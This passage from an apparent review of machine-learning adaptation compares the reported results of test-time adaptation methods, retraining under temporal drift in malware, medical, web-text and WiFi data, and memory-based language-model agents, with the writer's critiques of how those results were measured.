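How much a method's speed matters depends on the application. A hospital that processes its scans overnight can wait for a slow method to finish. Alfarra and colleagues also slowed the data stream by a factor of up to 16. Of the five methods they compared, SHOT ranked last on the slowest streams and second on the fastest. EATA ranked first at every speed.

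### Deadlines in milliseconds

In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) criticise the constant-speed test because it ties the speed of the stream to the speed of the model. A slower static network therefore receives a slower stream, whereas a real camera's frame rate does not depend on the network. They set the arrival times in milliseconds instead.

They also object to the free substitute for skipped batches. Running a second network alongside the adapting one takes memory and computing power that a small device may lack. Without a substitute, the system's score is

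U = α × a_served,

where α is the share of batches that the model serves and a_served is its accuracy on them. In the earlier example, the adapting model would score 0.5 × 55% = 27.5%, well below the static model's 40%. To break even while serving half of the batches, it would need an accuracy of 80%.

Another problem is that the constant-speed test rounds processing time up to a whole number of batch intervals. If batches arrive every 100 milliseconds, it treats a method that needs 101 milliseconds like one that needs 200, and both adapt to half of the batches. Sreeram and colleagues instead keep the latest batch in memory until the next arrives, so a method that finishes slightly late can still process it. Under their rule, a method that needs 150 milliseconds would process two-thirds of the batches. The adapting model in the example would then score 36.7%, still less than the static one.

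Hard deadlines don't suit every application, so *Tempora* includes two other measures. One, for interactive systems, gradually lowers the value of a correct answer as delay increases. For example, the value could be multiplied by 1/(1 + d/h), where d is the added delay and h is the delay that halves the value. If h is 200 milliseconds, the model with 55% accuracy is worth more than the one with 40% only if adaptation adds less than 75 milliseconds. The other measure sets a total budget for adaptation, as on a drone with a limited battery. Once the budget runs out, the model stops adapting and only makes predictions.

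Sreeram and colleagues compared nine methods on the 15 ImageNet corruptions under 16 time constraints, 240 comparisons in all. CMF, which won most often without time limits, lost 211 of them, and its score was on average 15% below the winner's. No other method won consistently either, since the best choice depended on both the corruption and the time constraint. Rankings also changed in tests with other networks, data sets and hardware.

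These rankings compare adapting methods with each other, so a lower rank for CMF doesn't mean that the static network was more accurate. They show that accuracy measured without a time limit is a poor basis for an operator's choice of method.

### Fifteen methods on the same starting models

The network that a method starts from can also determine the result, as *RDumb* showed by comparing image networks. Zhao and colleagues found that the benefit of adaptation varied greatly with the quality and properties of the pretrained model. In their tests, no method could handle every common kind of shift, even under its best conditions.

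The difficulties included label shift and changes in misleading correlations. For example, a network may learn to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them. If new photographs show these birds on land, the network may be confidently wrong, and raising its confidence won't correct the error.

Many recent methods start from a vision-language model, which learns to match images with text. CLIP, the best-known model of this kind, classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest match. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 adaptation methods for such models on 15 data sets, all under the same conditions. Most earlier papers had taken their baseline results from other papers, which often used different models, phrases or image processing.

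Eight of the methods treat each image separately. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from 2022, was the first of these. It makes 63 altered copies of an image, selects the versions on which CLIP is most confident, and adjusts the text prompt to make the average prediction over them more confident. It then classifies the image and discards the adjustment. Since nothing carries over to the next image, TPT is closer to using extra computing time on each prediction than to lasting adaptation.

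The other seven methods use information from earlier images. For example, TDA stores earlier images that CLIP classified confidently, and BoostAdapter also uses altered views of the current image. ECALP links similar images and class descriptions in a graph and spreads predictions along the links. The table compares some of the methods. Its accuracies and calibration errors are for CLIP with a ResNet-50, and its times are for CLIP with a transformer.

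| Method | Ten specialised data sets | Five ImageNet data sets | Calibration error, specialised sets | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static CLIP | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.7% | 70.5 |
| TPT | 57.8% | 47.2% | 11.3% | 441.5 |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 46.2% | 6.6% | 442.2 |
| ZERO | 55.8% | 47.5% | not measured | 384.3 |
| TDA | 58.1% | 45.8% | 9.2% | 73.9 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 48.1% | 17.3% | 188.2 |
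| ECALP | 59.4% | 46.1% | 32.2% | 77.5 |

TPT gained 2.0 points on the specialised data sets, which cover subjects such as flowers, cars and satellite images. None of the six newer single-image methods in this comparison matched that gain. On the ImageNet data sets, the best of them, ZERO, led TPT by only 0.3 points.

The methods that carry information forward did somewhat better than the paper's title suggests. ECALP gained 3.5 points over static CLIP on the ten specialised data sets, almost twice as much as TPT. It improved accuracy on all ten, and treating each data set as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4 to 4.7 points, so the gain doesn't depend on one favourable data set. The interval isn't from the paper, and it is somewhat optimistic because ECALP was the best of many methods.

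Some average gains come mostly from one data set. A version of the method DMN gained an average of 2.1 points over the same ten data sets, but it gained 14.1 points on satellite images alone. Without those images, the average gain falls to 0.8 points.

ECALP took only 10% longer than static CLIP, while TPT took more than six times as long. If images arrived as fast as static CLIP can process them, TPT could adapt to only one in seven, which would cut its gain from 2.0 points to about 0.3.

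### A stronger or fine-tuned starting model

Sheng and colleagues then replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a similar model trained on image-text pairs with a different objective. Static SigLIP scored 73.9% on the specialised data sets, compared with 63.7% for static CLIP with the same type of transformer. Changing the starting model raised accuracy by 10.2 points, whereas adding TPT to this version of CLIP raised it by 1.1.

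Adapting SigLIP brought little further benefit on these data sets. Of the seven single-image methods tested, only TPT raised accuracy, by 0.2 points, and one lowered it by 5.0. On the ImageNet data sets, ZERO raised accuracy by 4.5 points, but three-quarters of this gain came from one collection of photographs that standard networks misclassify, where accuracy rose from 45.1% to 61.8%.

Adaptation also gained less when the model had already been fine-tuned with labels. Sheng and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned with CoOp, which learns a better text prompt from 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class. TPT's gain on the specialised data sets then fell from 2.0 to 0.9 points, and ECALP's fell from 3.5 to 2.3. When they started from MaPLe, which also tunes the image side of the model, four single-image methods lowered accuracy, but ECALP still gained 3.2 points.

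The results varied most with TeCoA, which trains CLIP to resist adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker has changed slightly to cause mistakes. Only one of the single-image methods raised accuracy on ordinary images, by 0.3 points. ECALP raised it by 5.0 points, from 36.2% to 41.2%, but static CLIP without TeCoA training reached 55.8%. DPE, which also carries information forward, halved accuracy to 18.2%, although it had gained 1.8 points on CLIP without TeCoA training.

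These comparisons may even favour adaptation slightly, because Sheng and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended, and the developers may have chosen those settings on some of the same data sets.

### More accurate, but too confident

A user who acts on a prediction often needs to know how reliable it is. Calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident in a group of predictions but right on only 60% of them, that group's error is 30 percentage points.

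Every method that Sheng and colleagues measured had a higher calibration error than static CLIP. ECALP, the most accurate on the specialised data sets, had the highest error there, at 32.2%, compared with 5.7% for static CLIP. C-TPT, which adds a penalty to TPT to limit calibration error, kept it to 6.6% and still gained 1.5 points in accuracy. Adaptation can therefore improve accuracy without making a model much more overconfident, but a comparison of accuracy alone would favour TPT and leave out C-TPT's lower calibration error.

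Static CLIP with a transformer classified 1.8% of adversarial images correctly, and TPT 1.9%. ZERO and R-TPT, which combine the predictions for many altered copies of each image, reached almost 38%. This gain is much larger than any of the methods achieved on ordinary images. But Sheng and colleagues designed the attacks against static CLIP, so an attacker who knew which method was running might lower accuracy further.

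For methods with a memory, adversarial images can also affect predictions on the ordinary images around them. When Sheng and colleagues mixed adversarial images into the stream, average accuracy on the ordinary images fell from 58.1% to 56.5% for TDA and from 57.5% to 55.6% for a version of DMN. That left TDA slightly above static CLIP's 55.9% and the DMN version slightly below it. The researchers suspect that some methods store the adversarial images and then treat them as typical examples of a class.

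### Which classes share a batch

Many benchmarks shuffle their images, so each batch contains a broad mix of classes. But a camera in a real kitchen might record the same few objects for an hour. A method that relies on a broad mix may then assign images to classes that aren't there.

*Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that some methods that classify all the images in a batch together lost accuracy sharply when the batch contained few classes. It introduces StatA, which limits how far its description of each class can move from the original model's. *GRAFT* (2026) repeats these tests on eleven data sets, where static CLIP averaged 65.2%. StatA scored between 67.4% and 70.4%, depending on how many classes shared a batch, a gain of 2.2 to 5.2 points.

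Both papers also vary how strongly the images in a stream cluster by class. In the newer results, TDA gained 2.5 points over static CLIP on a weakly clustered stream but only 1.6 on a strongly clustered one. StatA's gain rose from 1.8 to 4.3 points because each batch contained many examples of a few classes, so about 2.5 points of the larger gain came from the order of the images. Like the benefit from runs of the same label, this extra gain is useful only if images arrive in similar clusters in the intended application.

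The method that *GRAFT* proposes scored 70.8% on the strongly clustered stream when it could use each batch to improve its predictions for that same batch. It still scored 70.3%, a gain of 5.1 points, when it had to predict each batch before learning from it. This version meets the stricter test of online accuracy and shows that most of the benefit came from earlier batches.

Batch size can also affect accuracy. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) reports that Tent's results on CIFAR-10-C changed considerably as batches grew from 1 image to 16, but less beyond that. Some smaller gains vary less with batch size. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports that its method raised accuracy on renderings of ImageNet objects from 41.8% to between 43.5% and 43.6% for every batch size from 1 to 128. An operator could count on this gain of 1.7 points even if images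 arrived one at a time, at least on similar images.

Other streams contain objects from classes the model doesn't know. The model should have low confidence in its answers for these objects, but a method that lowers entropy pushes it towards a confident choice among the known classes. Sheng and colleagues tested single-image methods by removing half of the classes from the possible answers. Static CLIP gave an image from a remaining class higher confidence than one from a removed class in 66.2% of comparisons. Adaptation reduced this to between 62.1% and 65.6%.

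Newer methods try to filter out unknown objects before learning from a batch. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) tested four methods for unreliable or unfamiliar data on corrupted photographs mixed with images of unknown classes. Some of these classes were quite similar to the known ones, such as garlic bread when hot dogs were a known class. The filters let some unknown images through, and the methods struggled to classify known objects accurately while also detecting unknown ones. A method judged only by its accuracy on known classes could appear to improve while becoming worse at detecting unknown ones.

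## Does adaptation help when the change comes from the world and not from the experimenter?

When researchers add noise to a photograph of a dog, they know how the image has changed and that it still shows a dog. Changes in the world are harder to describe because several usually happen at once. In hospital records, new treatments appear while the mix of patients shifts. In lists of research papers, some subjects grow and the labels can change meaning. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", a phrase that used to suggest a paper on computer security and has become more common in machine learning.

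Labels also arrive later when the change comes from the world. Researchers who corrupt a photograph already know its label, but antivirus verdicts on an Android app can take about a year to stabilise, according to earlier research cited in *TESSERACT* (2018), a study of malware detection.

Natural change may also do little harm. Severe artificial corruption greatly reduces a static image classifier's accuracy, leaving adaptation a lot to recover. A static model of a slowly changing subject might lose only a point or two of accuracy over several years, so updating it might not be worthwhile.

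### A fall in accuracy is not a gain from updating

Suppose a model scores 90% on data from the year it was trained and 80% on data from five years later (these figures are invented). If a model retrained on recent data scores 83% on the same later items, retraining gains 3 points. The other 7 points of the drop remain because the later items are harder for both models.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how much models' performance fell over time, but not how much adapting the models would improve it. They tested four standard types of model on 32 data sets and found a fall in 91% of the 128 pairs. The tasks were to predict the next day's weather in Basel, waiting times at a hospital, flight delays and share prices.

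For each pair, the researchers simulated 20,000 deployments. They trained the model on one year of data ending at a random date t₀, tested it again dT days later, and computed

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the predictions and the true values. A ratio of 2 means that this error has doubled.

Vela and colleagues found that some models performed well for a long time and then failed suddenly. They used only data without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first, so an operator would have had little warning. On the same weather data, a neural network failed after about a year while a linear model stayed accurate, so failure depended on the model as well as the data.

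The study can't show how much updating would have helped, because it didn't test an updated model on the same later data. If flight delays became more erratic, a freshly trained model would have made larger errors too. The 128 pairs are far from independent, since 15 of the data sets come from US airports and 11 are share prices. The paper doesn't state how large an increase in error counts as degradation. The 91% figure is a good reason to monitor deployed models, but an operator can't tell from it whether to retrain them.

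### Portraits, patients and headlines

Wild-Time, the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, covers six tasks. The models predict gender from American yearbook portraits, land use from satellite images, and the topic of a news story or research paper from its title. The two medical tasks use diagnosis and treatment codes to predict whether a patient will die in hospital or return within 15 days.

In the main protocol, researchers split the data at a fixed date, such as 1970 for portraits, then train on the earlier data and test on the later data. The table compares three of the 13 methods. Ordinary training pools all the past data. Fine-tuning goes through the past data in date order, so recent data have more influence. CORAL-T, an invariance method, is designed to make the network represent data from different periods in a similar way.

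| Task | Period covered | Ordinary, past data | Ordinary, later data | Fine-tuning, later data | CORAL-T, later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 1930–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Satellite images | 2002–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% | 44.3% | 49.4% |
| Return to hospital | 2008–2019 | 73.0% | 61.3% | 62.2% | 57.3% |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9% | 72.9% | 63.4% | 78.0% |
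| News headlines | 2012–2018 | 79.4% | 70.4% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| Research papers | 2007–2022 | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 42.3% |

The figures for death in hospital give the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, rather than the model's accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

Models trained the ordinary way scored between 4 and 18.5 points lower on later data. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

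Neither fine-tuning nor CORAL-T was reliably better than ordinary training. Fine-tuning gained 4.4 points over ordinary training on research papers but lost almost 10 on satellite images. CORAL-T was better only at predicting deaths. Five of the 13 methods ranked first on at least one of the six tasks, but none beat ordinary training by more than 5.1 points. Some of these leads could be due to chance, because each method had only three training runs and the results of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points on deaths and 6 on portraits.

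Under the fixed split, training stops at the cut-off date for every method, including continual-learning methods such as fine-tuning. The table therefore compares static models that learned from the same past in different ways. Wild-Time also has a streaming protocol, in which researchers update the model at each time step and test it on the next few. But models trained the ordinary way are also updated on the new data, so the streaming results don't show how much better an adapting model does than a frozen one.

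In the streaming tests, invariance methods beat continual-learning methods in more cases, with satellite images, headlines and research papers as exceptions. Yao and colleagues note that they didn't limit how much past data the invariance methods could store. An operator who must delete old records might therefore see a different ranking.

### Two years of Android malware

*TESSERACT* includes both a frozen classifier and updated versions of it. The researchers trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. They required every training app to be older than every test app. Malicious and harmless apps also had to come from the same months, because a classifier could otherwise tell them apart by age.

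Finally, the share of malware in the test had to match the share in real use, estimated at about 10%. As with the shadow on the X-rays, the probability that an alarm is correct depends on the class proportions. If a detector catches 80% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, 64% of its alarms are correct when 10% of apps are malicious, but over 99% are correct when 90% are.

The table gives the F1 score averaged over 24 months, with half weight for the first and last months. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of malware caught. ALG1 and ALG2 are published detectors. In the partial updates, the researchers labelled only the apps the detector was least certain about, a strategy called active learning.

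| Monthly update | Labels over two years | ALG1 | ALG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.577 | 0.317 |
| 1% of new apps | 709 | 0.708 | 0.456 |
| 5% of new apps | 3,589 | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| 10% of new apps | 7,189 | 0.796 | 0.656 |
| All new apps | 71,988 | 0.818 | 0.679 |

Labelling 10% of the apps produced 91% of the full gain for ALG1 and 94% for ALG2. Labelling 1% produced more than half of it for ALG1. The paper cites an estimate that an average company could label 80 apps a day. At that rate, labelling all the apps would take 900 days, longer than the test, whereas 10% would take 90 days and 1% would take nine.

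Part of ALG2's gain came from a poor starting point. When the researchers removed harmless apps from its training data until half of the remainder were malicious, the frozen detector's score rose from 0.317 to 0.527 without any new labels. They chose this proportion using only data from the training year. With this training mix, full monthly retraining added 0.21 instead of 0.36. A third detector, a deep neural network, scored 0.64 without updates, close to ALG2's 0.656 with 10% of the new apps labelled.

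The researchers also tried setting uncertain apps aside for manual inspection. ALG1 then scored 0.717 on the rest, but inspectors would have had to check 10,283 apps. Labelling 7,189 apps and retraining gave a better score for less work.

These gains may be somewhat optimistic because the monthly updates used antivirus verdicts that had already had time to settle. An operator retraining in March 2015 would have had only the verdicts available then. *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version, also warns that retrained classifiers may still perform inconsistently over time.

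More recent work also supports retraining with fewer labels. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) combines active learning with semi-supervised learning, which also trains on unlabelled apps. It reports that, with up to 90% fewer labels, this performs comparably to fully labelled retraining on both Android and Windows malware. *CITADEL* (2025) tests a similar approach on four Android benchmarks. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) introduce one of these benchmarks in *LAMDA* and argue that older data sets cover too short a time and too few malware families to test drift properly.

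### Hospital records

The evidence on medical models is weaker. To protect patients' privacy, the records in Wild-Time give the date of each admission only as a three-year range. The training data therefore contain two periods, and a continual-learning method can update only once, from the first to the second.

The effect of that update depended on what the model predicted. EWC, which limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier data, beat ordinary training by 5.1 points at predicting a return to hospital but did 10.8 points worse at predicting deaths. The records for both tasks come from the same collection and years, so a hospital couldn't assume that an update that helps one of its models would help another.

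*Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022, a period that includes the early years of the pandemic. The later reports differed in length, vocabulary, patients' ages and the share of patients with fractures.

The researchers compared standard training with training that also used the "impression", the radiologist's summary. For a small model with about 1 billion parameters, adding the impression raised the average F1 from 0.615 to 0.750 and made it steadier over time. A similar model about four times as large scored 0.871 with standard training and 0.893 with the impression added. None of these models learned from reports after 2017, so both gains came from better static models. The researchers didn't test whether updating the models with later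 reports would have raised F1 further.

Hospitals also have reasons to be wary of automatic updates. Vela and colleagues warn that retraining can make a model forget older patterns or settle on worse parameters, and note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided it for such reasons. Retraining also requires reliable labels for recent patients, which may take a lot of manual work to produce.

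### Eleven years of web pages

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so updating it requires no human labels. It mainly requires computing time. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) studied the trade-off between updating a model and saving computing time, using 114 snapshots of the web from May 2013 to July 2024.

They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot and then continued training it on each later one. They compared it with seven models trained from scratch, one about every two years, on all the snapshots available by then. They chose the settings for the monthly updates using only the first ten snapshots, so they did not tune on most of the period they tested.

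The models were scored by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. The table shows the logarithm of each model's perplexity divided by that of a model trained on all the snapshots. A value of 0 means the two perplexities are equal, and 0.05 means the model's perplexity is about 5% higher.

| Test text | New text only, current month | New text only, later months | Half old text, current month | Retrained every two years, current month |
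|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.007 | 0.037 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| PyTorch manuals | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.032 | 0.057 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.008 | −0.028 |
| NumPy manuals | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.008 |

The column for later months shows how each monthly model performs on text from after its last update, which estimates how much worse a model does on new text if it is frozen. On general web pages, perplexity was about 17% higher for later months than for the current month. It also rose on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and on manuals for PyTorch, a software library released in 2016. It did not rise on mathematics answers or on manuals for NumPy, a much older library. This estimate is rough because the average over later months gives more weight to the earliest models, which had also trained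 on the least text.

Monthly updates on new text alone made the model forget. Its score on older web pages was 0.082, compared with −0.003 for the series retrained from scratch. The best compromise mixed in old text for half of each update and gradually reduced the size of the updates. It scored −0.002 on older pages, almost matching the retrained series, and 0.016 on current ones, where it beat that series. It also used 2.6 times less computation.

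Updating a model saves compute because it reuses earlier training. By the last snapshot, the updated model had trained on twice as much text as the final retrained model. When Li and colleagues trained both on the same amount of text, the updated model was worse on both old and current pages. But the retrained series had to start again seven times, so it used much more compute overall.

No single mixture of old and new text was best for every subject. Adding old text helped with mathematics, because the earliest snapshots were the most useful for that subject. It hurt with PyTorch, because much of the old text predates the library. Giving every past month an equal share of each update worsened the score on PyTorch manuals from −0.002 to 0.119.

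Updating also made little difference to general ability. On 22 standard tests of knowledge and language understanding, the model trained only on the first snapshot averaged 48.5%, the best updated model 50.1%, and the model retrained on all the snapshots 50.6%. Eleven years of monthly updates added at most 1.6 points, and some of that gain may have come from training on more text. The tests don't cover recent events, so they don't measure how well a model keeps up with them.

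### A different room, person or WiFi card

WiFi signals reflect off people and furniture, so a neural network can learn to tell from changes in the signal whether someone is walking or sitting down. *WiTTA-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests 20 ways of adapting such networks without labels when the room, the people or the WiFi card changes. Ten adapt batch by batch. The other ten train repeatedly on all the unlabelled test recordings before making their final predictions, so their scores aren't online accuracies.

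The table shows Tent, which adapts batch by batch, and SHOT++, which uses the whole test set. SHOT++ trains the network on its own predictions and on the extra task of predicting how far a recording has been shifted in time. The accuracies are averages calculated from the benchmark's results for each pair of rooms, groups of people or cards.

| Change | Data set | Static | Tent | SHOT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
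| New room | 7 people, 7 activities | 30.8% | 35.7% | 74.7% |
| New room | 30 people, 12 activities | 32.1% | 32.7% | 36.6% |
| New people | 30 people, 12 activities | 35.2% | 35.5% | 40.6% |
| New WiFi card | 7 people, 7 activities | 14.9% | 22.3% | 35.8% |

The static network identified about 99% of activities in the room where it was trained, so there was a lot of accuracy to recover when the room changed. After that change, SHOT++ gained 43.8 points on the data set with fewer people, recovering most of the loss, but only 4.5 points on the data set with more people. The data sets also differ in their activities, rooms and equipment, so we can't tell from these results which difference mattered.

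The gain also depended on the direction of the move and on the network. When a network trained in an exhibition space was used in a lounge, all ten batch-by-batch methods were less accurate than the static network, which scored 35.1%. Tent scored 31.6%. But with a different network, MobileNetV2, Tent raised accuracy on the same move from 15.1% to 42.9%.

With a new WiFi card, the static network did little better than guessing among the seven activities. SHOT++ more than doubled the static network's accuracy but was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time, so few users would accept it despite the gain.

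The researchers also moved networks through two new rooms in succession and concluded that the order of the rooms strongly affects accuracy. Their figures don't support this for Tent. In one comparison, they contrast accuracies of 41.6% and 30.0% in the same final room, but the two networks had initially trained in different rooms. When moved straight to the final room, the same networks scored 41.7% and 30.1%. Across both data sets, changing the order altered Tent's accuracy in a given room by at most 1.1 points. For TAST, a method that relies on the network's own labels, the difference reached 4.7 points.

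### When is periodic retraining enough?

Suppose a frozen model steadily loses r points of accuracy a month, and retraining restores it to full accuracy every m months. Its average loss is then about rm/2, which is roughly the most that continuous updating could add. For a model that loses 1 point a month, this limit is 6 points with yearly retraining and half a point with monthly retraining.

For the malware detector ALG1, monthly retraining probably captures nearly all of the gain. The frozen version's F1 score averaged 0.24 below the fully retrained version's over two years, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.02 a month. Continuous updating could therefore add only about 0.01. Label quality and quantity would matter far more than a faster schedule.

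The language models were retrained much less often, and on fast-changing subjects monthly updates beat retraining every two years. This was the case for current web pages, Stack Overflow and PyTorch manuals. For mathematics and NumPy, where r was close to zero, retraining every two years did better because it made fuller use of old text, and a model frozen for years would have lost little.

The calculation doesn't apply to sudden changes. A WiFi system moved to another room loses most of its accuracy at once and would stay inaccurate until the next scheduled retraining. It needs an update straight after the move, but may not need another if the new room stays the same. *WiTTA-Bench* doesn't test retraining with a few labelled recordings from the new room, which might be a simple alternative to the unlabelled methods.

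Retraining also means choosing how much history to use. Vela and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on three months or a full year of weather data. The errors of the network trained on three months followed the seasons more closely and reached higher peaks. A longer history would cover more seasons but include more outdated data. An operator comparing retraining schedules should therefore test several lengths of history too.

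## Do language-model agents that learn from experience beat the same agents without it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by querying a database, reading the result and deciding what to do next. The model's weights usually stay fixed between tasks, so the agent adapts by changing the text and software around the model, called the harness. In recent experiments, agents that kept their experience often did better when similar tasks returned, but most gained little or nothing on new kinds of task.

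### How an agent adapts with fixed weights

The simplest method keeps the history of earlier tasks in the context, the text given to the model before each reply. When an agent gets its eleventh question about a database, for example, the context includes the first ten, with every query and result. The history grows with each task, so it takes more computation to process and may eventually exceed the model's context limit.

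Other methods store less or show the model less at a time. The agent can write notes and read them before the next task. It can store past cases separately and retrieve the few that most resemble the new task. It can also rewrite its own instructions and, in some systems, the code that controls it. All these changes take effect at the next task, and an operator can read the stored text and delete wrong entries.

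Weight updates store what the agent learned in numbers that affect every reply and that people can't read directly. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, argue that retraining a language model after every session would cost too much, and that training it on a few recent interactions can damage its general abilities. But knowledge in the weights takes up no space in the context, and the agent can use it without first finding the right note.

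Researchers measure the effect of stored experience by running the same agent twice. The agent keeps what it stored from earlier tasks in the stateful run and starts each task without it in the stateless run.

### Six jobs with a hidden pattern

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) provides six sequences of 12 to 120 tasks for this comparison. The agents fix bugs in two software projects, map radio channels, predict survival from a fictional disease, query a database, play poker and forecast furniture sales. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that recurs from task to task. For instance, one poker opponent never folds, so an agent that remembers earlier hands can bet more when it holds good cards.

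The six jobs have different scoring scales, so the researchers divide each gain by the largest gain the agent could have made:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless)/(maximum − stateless).

If an agent scores 0.40 out of 1 without its history and 0.55 with it, its normalised gain is 0.15/0.60, or 25%. An agent that improves from 0.80 to 0.85 also has a normalised gain of 25%, although its score rose by only a third as much.

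The table groups some of the results by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from Anthropic and GPT-5.4 is from OpenAI. Claude Code and Codex are the two companies' coding agents, which automatically shorten their history as it grows. Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a list of lessons that it updates after every task. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | What the agent keeps | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
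|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Shortened history (Claude Code) | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Its own notes | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Retrieved memories (Mem0) | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Shortened history (Codex) | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | List of lessons (ACE) | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
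| GPT-5.4 | Its own notes | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as the full history with the same model and gained less than half as much, but not for Mem0, which matched the full history at the same cost. The sequences are also short enough to favour a full history, whereas an agent that had worked for a year would have far more to read.

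The results behind the 25.4% average differed widely between jobs. The best system gained most on sales forecasts and radio channels, and almost nothing on poker, bug fixing and the disease study. The two software projects are public, so the models may have known them from training, which would leave less to learn. The margins in the table show how much the results varied over five runs on the same six jobs. As with the 30 retrainings of the gas-sensor networks, they don't show how much the gain would vary in other jobs.

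A normalised gain of 100% isn't always possible either. In the radio task, a perfect score requires the agent to report all 13 channels from the first scan, but some of them barely appear in the first 30 scans. Even an ideal learner would therefore score below 100%, so 25.4% probably understates the share of the attainable improvement that the best system achieved.

A positive gain also doesn't make an agent the best choice. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a normalised gain of 6.2% with its full history, but on average it scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 did without any history.

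### When a remembered fact becomes wrong

The database job tests what happens when stored knowledge goes out of date. The agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. The database has obscure column names and lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. An agent that remembers such details needs fewer queries.

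After question 20, the researchers alter the database. They add a column with updated electronics prices but keep the old price column, so a query that uses the old column still runs without an error but returns an outdated price. They also rename one table and replace it with a new one, split some dates into separate columns, and delete part of the old dates.

Suppose a stateless agent needs three queries to find the right column and scores 0.80. An agent with correct notes needs one query and scores 0.93, a gain of 0.13. If its notes list the old column, it answers wrongly and scores 0, a loss of 0.80. One outdated fact can therefore cancel the benefit of memory on six other questions.

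Asawa and colleagues report that agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Memory still helped overall, and Claude Code had a normalised gain of 43.6% on the database job, including the questions after the change. Much of the best system's gain on this job came from questions on which the stateless agent scored zero.

The researchers also measured the gain on the first task after each change of conditions, before the agent got any feedback on the new ones. This gain was close to zero for ACE and for GPT-5.4 with its full history. Nearly all of their benefit came later, as the agents repeated tasks under the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes retained the most across changes, although it adapted less well to new information.

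### Learning one job and losing another

Even up-to-date memory can do harm if lessons from one kind of task interfere with another. Chen and colleagues tested this with agents that all used Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each agent worked through two to four groups of 50 training tasks, one group after another, and was told only whether it had succeeded. After each group, the researchers froze the agent and tested it on separate tasks from every group, including those it had not yet reached.

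The four sequences changed in different ways. In the topic sequence, the agent answered questions about three databases in turn. In the workflow sequence, it had to ask users for missing details in the first group of tasks and act without asking in the second. The domain sequence went from simulated science experiments to software tools and then to a database. The compound sequence combined all three kinds of change.

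The study compared three ways of adapting. ReasoningBank stores a memory of each finished task and retrieves the most similar one for each new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can rewrite the instructions, the memory files and the controlling code, but accepts a change only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks. The table shows the final gain over the original agent, in percentage points, averaged over the groups in each sequence.

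| | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.3 | −1.7 | −1.5 |
| Workflow | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Domain | 2.6 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Compound | 2.8 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean final gain | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Mean plasticity | 3.3 | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| Mean stability | −1.9 | −4.3 | −2.1 |

All three methods have a positive mean, but each mean comes from only four sequences. If each sequence counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for GEPA is about −2 to +10 points, and the intervals for the other two methods also include zero. These intervals aren't in the paper. The sequences share some groups of tasks, so they aren't fully independent.

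The last two rows of the table separate learning from loss. Plasticity is the gain on a group of tasks straight after the agent has trained on it. If B_k is the original agent's accuracy on group k and A_k is the accuracy just after training on that group, then

P_k = A_k − B_k.

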